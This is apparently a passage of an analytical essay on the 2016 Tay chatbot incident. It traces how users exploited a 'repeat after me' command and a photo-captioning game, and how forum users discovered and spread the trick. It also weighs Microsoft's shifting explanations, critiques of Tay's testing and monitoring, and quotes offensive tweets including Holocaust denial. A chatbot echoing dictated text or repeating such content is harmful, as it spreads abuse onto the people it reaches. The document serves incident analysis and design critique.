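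A bot that generates text could learn to copy if its training data contained enough conversations in which one person echoed another, but it would copy badly. If the model got each word right with probability 0.95, it would reproduce a 20-word sentence intact with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Invented usernames and odd spellings would be harder still, since models of that period usually worked with a fixed list of words. A single line of code can copy any text exactly, which is consistent with Ottenheimer's description of word-for-word copies and Walker's statement that Tay would return "any batch of words you gave her".

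It is even less plausible that users taught Tay the command that day. They would have had to train it to copy unfamiliar sentences within hours, and in Thomas's reconstruction someone stumbled on the phrase that afternoon and found it worked.

Thomas reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In Exploring Possibility Space, he argued that the command was "just too imperative" and not chatty. Software that is good at conversation is not much use for carrying out orders, and he gave the example of robots, which often handle commands with a completely different architecture from anything used for small talk. Other behaviour of Tay's, such as its uniform replies about Gamergate, also looked like rules overriding the conversational system. If Microsoft had already written rules to deal with trolls, another rule for a repeating game would not be unusual.

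His explanation of the rule's purpose was less convincing. He guessed that it was left over from early development, when only engineers were talking to the bot, and that they used it to feed sentences into the language system by hand and see what happened. He thought Microsoft's quality assurance should have found and removed it before release. Ottenheimer accepted this explanation and called the command a backdoor. He compared it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts the manufacturer's test cards, which someone will eventually leak.

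Thomas suggested that the command was meant to feed sentences to the language system, but he found no later tweet that reused dictated text, which undermines that explanation. His other suggestion, that the command was a stopgap from before the language system worked, remains possible.

Ottenheimer's own description raises another problem for the leftover theory, because in it Tay agreed to do its best before it copied anything. An engineer testing a program doesn't need a polite acceptance, which sounds more like something a writer would add to a game meant for the public. Tay did play games on command, and "repeat after me" is a game that most children know. If Microsoft intended people to play it, the mistake was in the design, because someone considered what a friendly user would ask a teenage bot to repeat but not what other Twitter users would. A chatbot company that commented under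 Thomas's post seems to have seen it this way, blaming the combination of a bad "repeat after me" idea and manual filtering.

Thomas acknowledged that he had not seen the code or the test results and might be wrong. The hand-written rule is by far the best explanation for the copying. It is unclear whether the rule was a forgotten tool or a deliberate game, but the little evidence available suggests it was a game.

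### The ALICE hypothesis

Thomas then tried to identify the software the rule had come from. A reader had commented that chatroom bots in the late 1990s had the same feature and used AIML, a markup language for writing chatbot rules. The best-known AIML chatbot is ALICE, which is free and has rules that anyone can copy and change.

An AIML rule, called a category, has a pattern, which is compared with the user's message, and a template, which supplies the reply. A star in the pattern stands for any words, and the template can put those words into the reply. If the pattern is REPEAT THIS * and the template is the starred words in quotation marks, a user who types "repeat this the moon is hollow" gets back "the moon is hollow". According to *Anatomy of ALICE*, the ALICE bot has roughly 41,000 categories, so nearly everything it can say comes from a rule that a person wrote.

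Thomas found a copy of ALICE's rules on GitHub, descended from a September 2001 version. The copy had categories for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He also tried both phrases on a live version of ALICE. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), he inferred from the results that Tay used the ALICE library or something similar, and that Microsoft had left old rules in place while adding its own.

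Ottenheimer regarded this as "scientific proof". The rules that Thomas found don't bear that out.

| Bot | The user writes | The bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE rules on GitHub | "repeat after me" | A request to have a conversation and "not play word games" |
| Live ALICE | "repeat after me" | "..." |
| ALICE, both versions | "repeat this", followed by a sentence | The sentence, in quotation marks |
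| Tay, as flyingpenguin describes it | "repeat after me", and then a sentence in a new message | Agreement, and then the sentence |

Unlike Tay, ALICE does not echo users who say "repeat after me." The GitHub version refuses to play. The live version replies with three dots, and Thomas thought that someone had deleted the words of the refusal after them. Only "repeat this" produces an echo, which ALICE gives in one step, in quotation marks, without first agreeing to anything. If Microsoft had copied ALICE's "repeat after me" rule unchanged, the trick would not have worked on Tay.

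The hypothesis could still hold if Microsoft's developers used a different descendant of ALICE in which the rule still echoed, or if they rewrote the rule. AIML can express the two-step game because it allows a rule to depend on what the bot said last. But nobody has produced either version of the rules, and if the developers wrote their own "repeat after me" rule, ALICE isn't needed to explain it. Any programmer could write one in a few minutes. The phrase is too common for its presence in both bots to be strong evidence of a link.

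A better test would have been to search the saved tweets for ALICE's distinctive stock answers to other questions. If Tay had carried a large part of ALICE's 41,000 categories, it should have given such answers now and then, and some would probably have been saved. Thomas's post reports no such match. He did ask the anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay whether it used ALICE and AIML, but the only thing under his question is a notice that someone removed their own comment.

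The evidence for a hand-written rule is good, but the evidence for ALICE is poor. Thomas's two posts are easy to conflate, as Ottenheimer did, but the weakness of the second is no reason to doubt the first. Neither post supports Ottenheimer's larger conclusion that AI "was not involved in this incident". A rule that copies text explains the tweets that users dictated, but not how Tay came up with its other replies.

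People who built much simpler bots than Tay had already run into uncooperative users. Whoever wrote the refusal in the GitHub version of ALICE had evidently met users who wanted to play word games and decided not to let them. *Anatomy of ALICE* is also wary of letting the public teach a chatbot. It warns that many users deliberately try to sabotage the bot with false information, and that a human editor, whom it calls the botmaster, would have to sort what they supply.

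### Captions for photographs

Besides the repeat command, users also turned Tay's built-in photo game against it. In the game, the bot circled a face and captioned it. BuzzFeed News showed a harmless example involving Trump, followed by one with a photograph of Hitler.

In this case the user supplied the picture and Tay added the words. The software had to find a face, which is much easier than identifying the person, and then choose one of its few remarks. Smerity described the feature as facial recognition, but if Tay could recognise Hitler, it evidently had not been programmed to act on that.

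When the list of captions is short, users can easily force the outcome. If the bot picks at random from 20 captions, a user who wants a particular compliment will get it after 20 attempts on average, and can see the whole list in about 72. Each attempt takes a few seconds and no skill. Once users know the list, they only have to choose the photograph.

Even a word filter that checked every outgoing tweet would not have caught this, because the caption is harmless on its own. To prevent such pairings of caption and photo, Microsoft would have had to identify notorious faces before captioning them or use only captions acceptable on a picture of anyone, and it is hard to write a joke that meets that standard.

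## Microsoft's explanation and the record of what forum users did

Microsoft explained Tay's tweets three times in the two days after the launch, and it gave a different cause each time.

Microsoft first explained Tay's replies in an email to reporters on the morning of Thursday 24 March. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported it by 11:07 am Eastern. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and wrote that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The company said these were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it" and that it was "making some adjustments", but did not mention an attack.

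Microsoft issued a second statement later the same day, probably by early afternoon Eastern, since BuzzFeed News checked Tay's timeline at 1 pm for an article with a phrase from the statement in its headline. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* printed the statement in full. Microsoft still called Tay a machine learning project, but it dropped the words "as it learns" and added that the project was "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical". It blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and said that it had taken the bot offline for that reason. Tay's farewell tweet had given sleep as the reason for leaving, although TechRadar reported that Microsoft had designed the bot to chat around the clock.

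On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, published an apology on the company's blog, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Its key sentence begins almost exactly like the one in Thursday's email, "Unfortunately, in the first 24 hours of coming online". The email's "effort" to "abuse" Tay's "commenting skills" then becomes an "attack" by people who "exploited a vulnerability".

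| | Morning of 24 March | Later on 24 March | 25 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Tay's learning | A "coordinated effort" to abuse its "commenting skills" | A "coordinated attack" on "a vulnerability" |
| People responsible | "some people" | "some users" | "a subset of people", and Microsoft for its "critical oversight" |
| Place of learning | Explains the bad replies | Only in the phrase "machine learning project" | A hope for the future, and a remark about AI in general |
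| Next step | Adjustments | Tay offline, adjustments | Repair the vulnerability; bring Tay back once Microsoft can better anticipate malice |

Lee also promised to address "the specific vulnerability". In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a system do something its owner did not intend. The phrase fits the "repeat after me" command much better than it fits a bot that had absorbed bad opinions from thousands of conversations, which would have no single flaw to repair. "Commenting skills" is vaguer and could refer to the command, to the photo game in which Tay commented on people's faces, or to Tay's ability to answer tweets.

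Lee did not name the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. He wrote that, as a result of the oversight, Tay had tweeted reprehensible "words and images". The command copied only text, so it could not have produced images, but the photo game did. Either Lee had more than one flaw in mind, or he was writing loosely about everything that went wrong that day.

He did write about learning, but only in general terms. He explained that Microsoft had put Tay on Twitter because more interaction was how "we expected to learn more and for the AI to get better and better". The "we" who would learn more are the staff, and the AI could get better even if its developers only retrained it every few months. He also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". That remark is about AI systems in general, and he didn't apply it to any tweet, though readers could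 take it as an admission that Tay had fed on the trolls' messages.

BBC's *Tay*, Fortune (2016) and The Washington Post all pointed out that Lee had not explained the flaw or the oversight. Reporters then turned to the explanation that Microsoft had dropped, that Tay had learned from users. PCWorld wrote that "many believe" Tay would both parrot a dictated phrase and add it to its vocabulary. CNNMoney (2016) described the command, then supposed that Microsoft's filtering hadn't covered the new things Tay learned. The news agency AFP had already given a similar account of Thursday's second statement. Its *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) attributed to Microsoft the view that an ill-willed campaign had set out "to teach her bad things", although the statement doesn't mention teaching.

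Of Microsoft's three statements, only the email from the first morning supports the usual account of Tay, and it is the weakest evidence of the three. Microsoft wrote it within about eleven hours of switching Tay off, when its staff may not yet have worked out what had happened, and the sentence about learning reads like a stock description of the product. But Microsoft never retracted it. If Microsoft knew that Tay had learned nothing from users, it could have said so on Friday, though it would have had to admit that a much-advertised feature did not exist.

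### Testing and filtering

Lee defended his team's preparation, saying it had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He did not describe any filter, study or test, or say how many people took part in the studies.

Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Someone testing for that wants to know whether a well-meaning user enjoys the chat. Security testers instead try to make the product misbehave before a stranger does. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, so the team must have thought about hostile users, but he doesn't mention asking anyone to act as one.

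Friendly testing is poor at finding this kind of flaw, even with many volunteers. Suppose one ordinary user in 1,000 would think of dictating something vile to the bot. A study with 200 people has only an 18 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), while Tay's 50,000 Twitter followers would include about 50, each of whom could show the others how to do it.

Public reports describe some of Tay's filtering. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites Ars Technica as reporting that Tay gave safe answers on certain hot topics, such as Eric Garner, and BuzzFeed's sources mentioned vulgarity filters.

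In Inquirer's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online*, Kristian Hammond, who studied AI at Northwestern University, said that Microsoft appeared to have made no effort to prepare responses to certain words or topics. That was an overstatement, because Microsoft had prepared some. Microsoft has not published the list that would show whether they amounted to "a lot".

Lee's other evidence of good preparation was XiaoIce, the older chatbot, which he said was delighting "some 40 million people" in China. Vanian had given the figure as 15 million on launch day, and Wikipedia, citing Ars Technica, gives 40 million conversations, not people. XiaoIce had apparently run without a major incident since late 2014, and BuzzFeed wrote that Microsoft's similar bot in Japan had caused no such trouble. Lee could fairly conclude that Microsoft's chatbots do not always go wrong in public.

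But the comparison is little help in judging whether Tay was ready for Twitter. Peter Bright of Ars Technica argued, in a passage that Santa Clara University reprints, that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment. Lee had made the same point when he presented Tay as an experiment to see whether such a bot would work in "a radically different cultural environment". If Microsoft was testing the effect of a new environment, XiaoIce's success could not show that Tay would be safe there.

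### When the forum found the command

The best chronology of what forum users did comes from Russell Thomas of Exploring Possibility Space, who read the threads on /pol/ within days. He dates the first thread, titled "Tay - New AI from Microsoft", to 11:00 on 23 March. For hours the posters trolled the bot "essentially at random" and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" trick. At 16:55 somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with a demonstration that it worked.

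Thomas does not give a time zone for these times. The forum discovered Tay less than three hours after the launch if the times are Eastern, or nearly six hours after if they are Pacific.

The times in Thomas's post are almost certainly Pacific. He was studying at a university in Virginia, but he marked his updates "PDT", Pacific daylight time. Know Your Meme, citing an archived copy of a /pol/ post, puts the first one at around 2 pm Eastern, which matches 11:00 am Pacific. The match also suggests that Know Your Meme used "E.S.T." loosely for Eastern time, and that the thread did not open at 3 pm.

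| Event on 23–24 March | Pacific | Eastern | Time since first tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's first tweet | 5:14 am | 8:14 am | 0 |
| First known /pol/ thread | 11:00 am | 2:00 pm | 5 h 46 min |
| Twitter user finds the command | about 4:50 pm | about 7:50 pm | about 11 h 36 min |
| Instructions appear on /pol/ | 4:55 pm | 7:55 pm | 11 h 41 min |
| Farewell tweet | just after 9 pm | just after midnight | about 16 h |

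Tay's time online was nearly three-quarters over before the forum had instructions for dictating to it. This casts some doubt on Ottenheimer's claim on flyingpenguin that dictation was "almost always" behind the objectionable tweets. Anything offensive that Tay posted before about 7:50 pm Eastern either had another cause or was dictated by someone who had found the command earlier. The second is quite possible, because Thomas identified only the earliest use he could find, and thousands of people were talking to Tay that day, some of them in private messages.

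At 100 tweets a minute, Tay posted roughly 26,000 tweets after the instructions went up. Each dictated sentence took two tweets, because Tay first agreed to do its best. Microsoft seems to have deleted about 3,000 launch-day tweets. If all of them were dictated in those hours, dictation accounted for about 6,000 tweets, or nearly a quarter of Tay's output in that period. That is possible, since the trick was spreading fast, but it is a large share, and some of the deleted tweets may well have come from the afternoon.

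Thomas called the afternoon's trolling ineffective, meaning that it had not poisoned Tay. The posters did get replies that made them laugh, and Know Your Meme records that their messages were full of the board's favourite themes, including Hitler and Gamergate. The site counts 315 replies in the thread and more than 15 screenshots, from Kik and GroupMe as well as Twitter. Nearly six hours passed before anyone posted a reliable method, and in that time several hundred forum posts had produced a modest number of screenshots.

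### What "coordinated" could mean

People coordinate when they act on a plan or information that they have shared for a common purpose, so that their actions fit together. A group may choose a target, agree on a time and divide the work, or people may only pass on a method that each of them uses as they like. A thousand strangers who independently decide to be rude to a chatbot haven't coordinated, although the company that runs it may find it hard to tell the difference.

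The forum record contains no sign of a plan in which anyone assigned tasks or set a time. The opening thread had a neutral title and told people that the bot existed. Posters then showed one another what they had gotten Tay to say, much as people do with any new toy.

Microsoft's word "coordinated" is easier to defend from 7:55 pm Eastern, because users of /pol/ by then had a shared method and a common wish to embarrass the company. The instructions appeared within five minutes of the discovery on Twitter. A stranger could have noticed it, tried it, and written it up with a demonstration in that time, but the discoverer and the poster were more likely the same person or already in touch. The poster used a tripcode, a signature that 4chan generates from a password so that an anonymous user can prove that several posts are theirs, and so apparently wanted the credit.

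Microsoft was right that some users coordinated, if sharing instructions counts as coordination, but it has not shown that those users caused most of the damage. Lee did not say how many people were in his "subset of people," and no Microsoft statement mentions 4chan. The company may have had better evidence in its logs, which would show every message from every account on all three services.

Outsiders could partly check this with the tweets that mentioned Tay, about 122,000 of which Stuart Shulman had found for sale. A minute-by-minute count of those containing "repeat after me" would show when people started to use the command. A jump just after 7:55 pm Eastern would point to the forum, while a steady rise from the early afternoon would mean that Twitter users had worked out the command without help and that Thomas had found only one of several discoverers. Nobody seems to have published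 such a count.

There is less evidence about 8chan, a message board like 4chan with looser rules. BuzzFeed News reported that word of Tay spread there and that "factions of both communities" tricked the bot. Fortune wrote that many of the pranksters came from the two sites. Neither article links to an 8chan thread or gives a time, so it is unclear whether 8chan users joined before or after the instructions appeared on /pol/, or how many there were.

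Some people joined in without using a forum. BuzzFeed says that once it became clear that Tay could be made to say almost anything, "others took notice and joined in". It names one of them, the user who failed to provoke an anti-Semitic remark before successfully dictating a tweet to Tay. That exchange became one of the best-known examples of the attack, though he was an onlooker on Twitter. Other Twitter users could learn the method the same way, because anyone who opened the thread behind an offensive tweet would find the command three tweets above it.

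The Washington Post also describes "a sustained effort by some" Gamergate supporters to make Tay back their campaign, and quotes a tweet in which it seemed to do so. These supporters had their own reasons and target. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom the campaign had harassed for years, posted a screenshot overnight of Tay insulting her after another user's prompt, and complained that people had needed only hours to spoil the bot for her. Some Gamergate supporters surely read /pol/ as well, but the published record isn't enough to separate the groups.

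"Coordinated attack" is therefore a fair description of part of the evening, but it is misleading for the day as a whole. The phrase also helped Microsoft, because readers who picture an organised assault are less likely to ask why a child's game was enough to defeat the bot.

### What the critics blamed

Thomas blamed software quality assurance, the process of finding and removing defects before and after a release. He took Lee's phrase "critical oversight" to mean that Microsoft hadn't tested enough against trolls, and he thought that was the wrong failure to blame. If a developer had written the "repeat after me" rule, he argued, Microsoft could have caught it without anticipating trolls, by checking what each rule was for and removing those the public should not have. He noted that Lee's post doesn't mention any such process, and speculated that Tay might have had no dedicated quality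 engineers because it came from a research group rather than a product division. In a follow-up on Exploring Possibility Space, he warned that there were probably other hidden commands that the trolls had not found.

The forum's chronology partly supports him. Hostile users took hours to find the command by chance, so a tester imitating them for an afternoon might have missed it, though a colleague with the list of rules would have seen it at once.

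But his diagnosis depends on the command being a leftover. Quality assurance checks whether a product does what it is supposed to do. If the command was a deliberate game, which seems likelier, a tester would have typed "repeat after me" and something innocent, seen the sentence come back, and marked the feature as working.

Caroline Sinders, a researcher who tested and designed chatbot software, published *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) the day after the launch. She attributed the failure to interaction design, the work of deciding how a product should respond to what people do with it. She explained that developers usually train such a bot on questions paired with answers, so that it can give the same one or two answers to the thousand ways people may ask its name. For subjects that need more care, developers write fixed responses to particular words. Sinders observed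 that Microsoft had done this for Eric Garner but not for domestic violence, rape or Gamergate.

The Post's examples suggest that Tay could be talked into approving of Gamergate before it began sending nearly identical denunciations of it. If staff added the Gamergate rule that day, Sinders was right about the bot that Microsoft launched, despite the later denunciations. Thomas instead counted the rule as part of the filtering that Lee described. The tweets that the Post reproduces have dates but no times, so they don't show when staff added the rule.

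Sinders didn't think the trolls were especially wicked. People like to "kick the tires" of a machine, she wrote, and they run into walls in video games to see what breaks. Designers need that behaviour because it reveals what they have overlooked. So a company that puts a chatbot on Twitter, which has a history of harassment against women, must decide beforehand how it will respond to abuse. She concluded that a bot which "can be taught to be racist" has a design flaw, and that its makers are to blame.

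She assumed that Tay was being taught, and that a large share of racist questions would train it to be more racist. Her criticism holds without that assumption, because a bot that learns nothing and posts any sentence a stranger gives it is also badly designed for Twitter. In both cases, nobody planned for impolite users. Quinn said designers should ask themselves, "how could this be used to hurt someone". The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested measures that would have taken little effort. MIT Technology Review reports his advice that Tay should have refused to discuss words like "Holocaust", or answered with a stock line professing ignorance. The magazine added that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments.

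MIT Technology Review wrote that the abuse "should surprise nobody" at Microsoft. NDTV published a list of earlier bots that had similar problems, including Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan. Players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. The program learned from its previous conversations, and the problems began after the game became popular on Reddit. This doesn't show that anyone on Tay's team had these cases in mind, but they were public, and a search for ways chatbots fail would have found some of them.

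*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) classes Tay as learning software, meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software does not change itself after release, so if it misbehaves, some group of people understands the code well enough to trace the error to its cause. Developers of learning software lose that understanding, however competent they are, because the program in use is no longer quite the one they wrote.

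From this they conclude that the developers of such a system have an extra duty of care. Because developers know they can't predict how it will behave, they should expect unpleasant surprises and guard against them before release. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse," the three write. They had warned in 2008 that a developer's ignorance of what a program would later do was itself an ethical lapse, and wrote in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They read Lee's account of his filters and tests as evidence against him, because a team that took such precautions must have known that harm was possible.

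In his post, Lee wrote that Microsoft "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that doing AI right means trying things out "with many people and often in public forums". Miller and colleagues later rejected this argument. Companies routinely let the public find bugs in a trial version, which is acceptable because the developers can trace and repair each bug. Miller and colleagues argue that the same practice is not acceptable for software whose makers may be unable to explain what it did.

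Neither side establishes whether Tay's worst tweets came from learning or from a fixed rule. If Tay changed its program as people talked to it, the argument from learning software applies in full. If the tweets came from a fixed rule, developers could trace the error to a line of code, as with ordinary software, and Lee's promise to repair a specific vulnerability suggests that they had. The special duty would then have little to do with those tweets, and Microsoft would have broken only the ordinary duty to check what a feature could do.

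Miller and colleagues' complaint about monitoring holds in either case. They thought that people should have watched Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours, and claimed that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. That claim is too strong, because someone would have had to approve about 100 replies a minute before they were posted, for a bot that was supposed to answer at once. Monitoring Tay closely enough to know when to shut it down would have been easy. Suppose one employee read every twentieth tweet, or five a minute, and 3 per cent of Tay's tweets were offensive. The chance of seeing at least one offensive tweet within 20 minutes would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or over 95 per cent.

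They also wondered whether Microsoft had acted because of the tweets or the outcry, and whether it had left Tay running in order to learn more. If staff wrote the uniform Gamergate replies that day, as the Post suspected, then somebody at Microsoft knew before midnight Eastern that people were manipulating the bot, and chose to patch it while leaving it running. Microsoft is not known to have replied publicly to Thomas, Sinders or these three.

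As an alternative, Miller and colleagues recommended Candid, a social media platform whose learning software scored users' posts and withheld the worst. Such software also learns from how people talk, but it publishes nothing of its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft wanted to study conversation, and software that scores posts doesn't converse.

### The return on 30 March

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". The account came back five days later. The Loop's *Microsoft's troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016) dates the return to shortly after midnight Pacific (3 am Eastern) on Wednesday 30 March, and Meyer's article is stamped 3:59 am. Tay sent over 4,200 tweets in about 15 minutes, or 280 a minute, nearly three times its average on launch day.

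Meyer's observation that the bot was talking to itself suggests how the "You are too fast" warning could repeat so often. Suppose a limit on rapid messages produced the warning, Tay's tweet mentioned its own account, and the software did not check for messages from itself. Tay would then treat its own warning as a new message that had arrived too soon, and send another warning, repeating this several times a second until somebody switched it off.

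Between the warnings, Tay posted a joke about smoking drugs in front of the police and a photograph of the actor Jim Carrey at a computer, with a caption that described Tay as "the lamest piece of technology". Meyer saw no racism or misogyny this time.

Some observers first suspected a hack. The Loop quoted a blogger who reached that conclusion because he thought the new tweets looked nothing like the old ones "in style, structure, or sentience". Know Your Meme traces the theory to Exploring Possibility Space. According to a Quartz report quoted in Hobson (2016), others wondered whether the bot was running amok or Microsoft was testing something. Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake, and Wikipedia adds that this happened during testing. No evidence has emerged for the hacking theory, and a loop explains the change of style. Thomas's mistake about the hack doesn't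 undermine his chronology of the forum, which rests on dated posts, but it does show that he was reasoning about Microsoft's software from the outside.

The accident was certainly a failure of control, since Microsoft had just apologised for one unsupervised bot and then let it loose again while working on it. It is sometimes cited as proof that the promised fix had failed, but there is no record of anyone testing whether the "specific vulnerability" was still open. To test it, someone would have had to type "repeat after me" during those 15 minutes and get an answer other than the warning.

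For the same reason, the absence of racist tweets is weak evidence in Microsoft's favour. Only the tweets outside the loop count, out of the 4,200 in total. If there were 30 of them, and 3 per cent of Tay's ordinary replies were still offensive, the chance that all 30 would be clean is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. It was also the middle of the night in America, when few trolls were awake to provoke Tay.

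The drug joke is more informative, but about Tay's persona, which the returning bot evidently still used. Vanian had already noticed Tay's fondness for marijuana on launch day, and Microsoft either had not filtered the subject or did not mind it. The warning about speed may have been new, because the reports from launch day don't mention it, and limiting rapid messages is a sensible precaution after an attack by people who kept trying until something worked. If so, the loop came from one of the adjustments. But the warning may already have existed on 23 March, when few people may have typed fast enough to see it.

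After the accident, Microsoft told CNBC that Tay would remain "offline while we make adjustments". It had also used the word "adjustments" on the first morning. A few months later it released another bot, Zo, which a later account in the AI Incident Database calls a "politically correct" version of Tay. Zo ran until 2019. It shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects, much as Azhar and Sinders had recommended for Tay. If a user kept pressing, it left the chat with a line such as "im better than u bye".

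## Offensive replies that nobody dictated

Dictation cannot explain every offensive tweet, because reporters found several that Tay posted in reply to ordinary messages. The well-known examples are about the comedian Ricky Gervais, the Holocaust, Caitlyn Jenner and feminism. Some are much easier to check than others.

### What the users had typed

The best-documented example is Tay's tweet about Ricky Gervais. The Verge describes an unremarkable conversation, including the stock internet joke "new phone who dis?", before the user asked, "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?" Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The correct answer, as The Washington Post noted, was yes. The Verge called the tweet "unprompted", which is a little misleading because a user had asked a question. But nobody had supplied the words, and the cached thread reproduced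 in Exploring Possibility Space confirms that the user had not given the repeat command.

The Holocaust reply is less well documented. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Tay was asked "Did the Holocaust happen?" and answered "It was made up." JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) adds that an emoji of clapping hands followed. Both articles rely on the International Business Times for Tay's tweets, so they may amount to a single report. Wikipedia uses the exchange as its example of an inflammatory reply that did not involve the repeat command.

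There is no known cached or archived copy of that thread. New America cites Gizmodo's *Here Are the Microsoft Twitter Bot's Craziest Racist Rants* for the exchange. Gizmodo warned that Microsoft had deleted virtually all the tweets and that some of the few surviving screenshots might be fake. It still thought that things had gone badly wrong, because Microsoft had acknowledged the trolling. The exchange is probably genuine, but nobody can read what the user typed before the question. If he had already sent messages about conspiracy theories, they may have influenced the reply.

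Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion, had come out as a transgender woman in 2015. According to The Verge, users only had to tweet her former name, "Bruce Jenner", at Tay to get replies about her. One reply called her a hero and "a stunning, beautiful woman!" Another said that she "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" The Verge states that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either sentence. The Washington Post published its own screenshot of Tay giving two opposite opinions of Jenner in one conversation. A reporter's screenshot is better evidence than a troll's, but the reporter still chose what to show, and the full threads are gone.

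The feminism tweets are the hardest to interpret. The Verge reported that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", but also wrote "gender equality = feminism" and "i love feminism now". The article gives the user's message for none of the four, and it reports only of the Jenner replies that Tay had not been asked to repeat them. DW lists the "cancer" tweet among the things that users got Tay to write, so a user may well have dictated it.

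| Subject | User's message | Tay's reply | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Gervais | Whether he is an atheist | He learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism" | A picture of the cached thread |
| The Holocaust | Whether it happened | "It was made up" | Screenshots and quotations |
| Caitlyn Jenner | Her former name | Admiring in one tweet, hostile in another | A newspaper's screenshot and quotations |
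| Feminism | Not recorded | Two hostile tweets, two friendly ones | Quotations |

News outlets print other notorious tweets without showing any user's message. JTA and The Washington Times print one that says Hitler was right, and Business Insider prints one that blames George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and praises Hitler. Users may or may not have dictated these tweets, so counting them as Tay's own replies, as some accounts do, is a guess.

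### An old tweet and an odd sentence

Stephen Merity, known as Smerity, offered the best-known alternative to the idea that users had corrupted the bot. By 26 March he had published an argument that Tay was "toxic before human contact". He thought that many of Tay's worst tweets repeated text Microsoft had collected before the launch, and that it was entirely possible the bot did no online learning.

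Smerity's only evidence that Tay's offensive tweets were repeats is the witty reply that duplicated a month-old response. That reply is not offensive, so he has not traced a single offensive tweet to an older source. His summary nevertheless treats it as established that many of the worst tweets were old, while the body of the post says only that a reader would "likely find" such repeats.

The match between Tay's tweet and the older one suggests that Tay could post a sentence from its training data nearly unchanged, without a user supplying it that day. The older tweet was also a reply, and retrieval bots store their text as replies. If Microsoft did take the sentence from Twitter, it was still collecting data shortly before the launch. But a good joke may have dozens of copies, and Microsoft may have collected a different one from the one Smerity found.

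Smerity's guess about Tay's design doesn't fit his evidence very well. He thought Tay probably generated its replies with a recurrent neural network, like the Google model trained on film subtitles. Such a network can memorise whole sentences, and Smerity says Tay was "at best overfitting", which means memorising examples instead of learning a general pattern from them. But the replies he quotes from Google's model don't look like copies. When someone asked it about the purpose of existence, it answered, "to find out what happens when we get to the planet earth." A version trained on help-desk conversations asked whether a machine ran Windows just after the user had said it ran Linux. A retrieval bot, by contrast, can only copy whole sentences.

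The award mentioned in the hostile reply about Jenner must be the one from *Glamour* magazine, which named Jenner a woman of the year in the autumn of 2015. The reply reads like somebody's indignant reaction to that news, which was several months old when Tay posted it. This is the best sign in any of the notorious tweets that the words came from the training data, though a user could have typed the same complaint to Tay earlier on launch day.

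On Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas instead called the Gervais tweet a fairly typical computer-generated sentence that drew on a large body of text. He thought the software had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and wrongly applied them to Gervais. If the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same structure to reply that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Thomas added that software often makes such mistakes, and that people overlook them when the sentences are short, much as adults find meaning in what small children say.

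Thomas made up the second sentence, which weakens this attractive reading. He had only one tweet to go on, and Smerity had only one match. If Tay filled in a pattern, some of its other 96,000 tweets should describe someone else learning from the inventor of something. If Tay had stored the sentence, other people who asked about Gervais and atheism should have received it word for word, and it should appear in a tweet from before the launch. Neither Thomas nor Smerity reports looking for such tweets.

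The stored sentence seems the more likely of the two explanations. Gervais is famous for his atheism, and people who argue about atheism online often bring up Hitler. Somebody could easily have written the line in such an argument, either seriously or to mock people who make such claims. That would also explain why it is grammatical, pointed and rather funny, which computer-generated sentences of that length seldom were in 2016.

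### How XiaoIce picked its replies

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine. The commenter wrote that Tay deserved no more blame than Google does for an offensive result after a "googlebomb", a campaign in which many people link a phrase to a chosen page to push it up the rankings. Thomas replied that he could believe this, but suggested that Tay's core might be something like autocomplete, which is closer to generation.

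Nobody has verified the comment, but it sounds quite plausible given the description of XiaoIce that Microsoft has since published. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes a "chat index" of exchanges between people, which the bot searches with methods like those of web search.

The full procedure is in the account by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. XiaoIce retrieves a reply as follows:

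1. The developers collect pairs, each consisting of a message and the reply somebody gave to it, from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and comments on news articles. After the launch, they also add XiaoIce's own conversations.
2. They clean the collection. They delete pairs that contain personal information, garbled code, spelling mistakes or "inappropriate content", and keep only replies that suit XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old girl.
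3. They index the pairs with Lucene, a free search program, so that XiaoIce can find each reply through the message that prompted it.
4. When a user writes something, XiaoIce searches the index by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and fetches up to 400 candidate replies.
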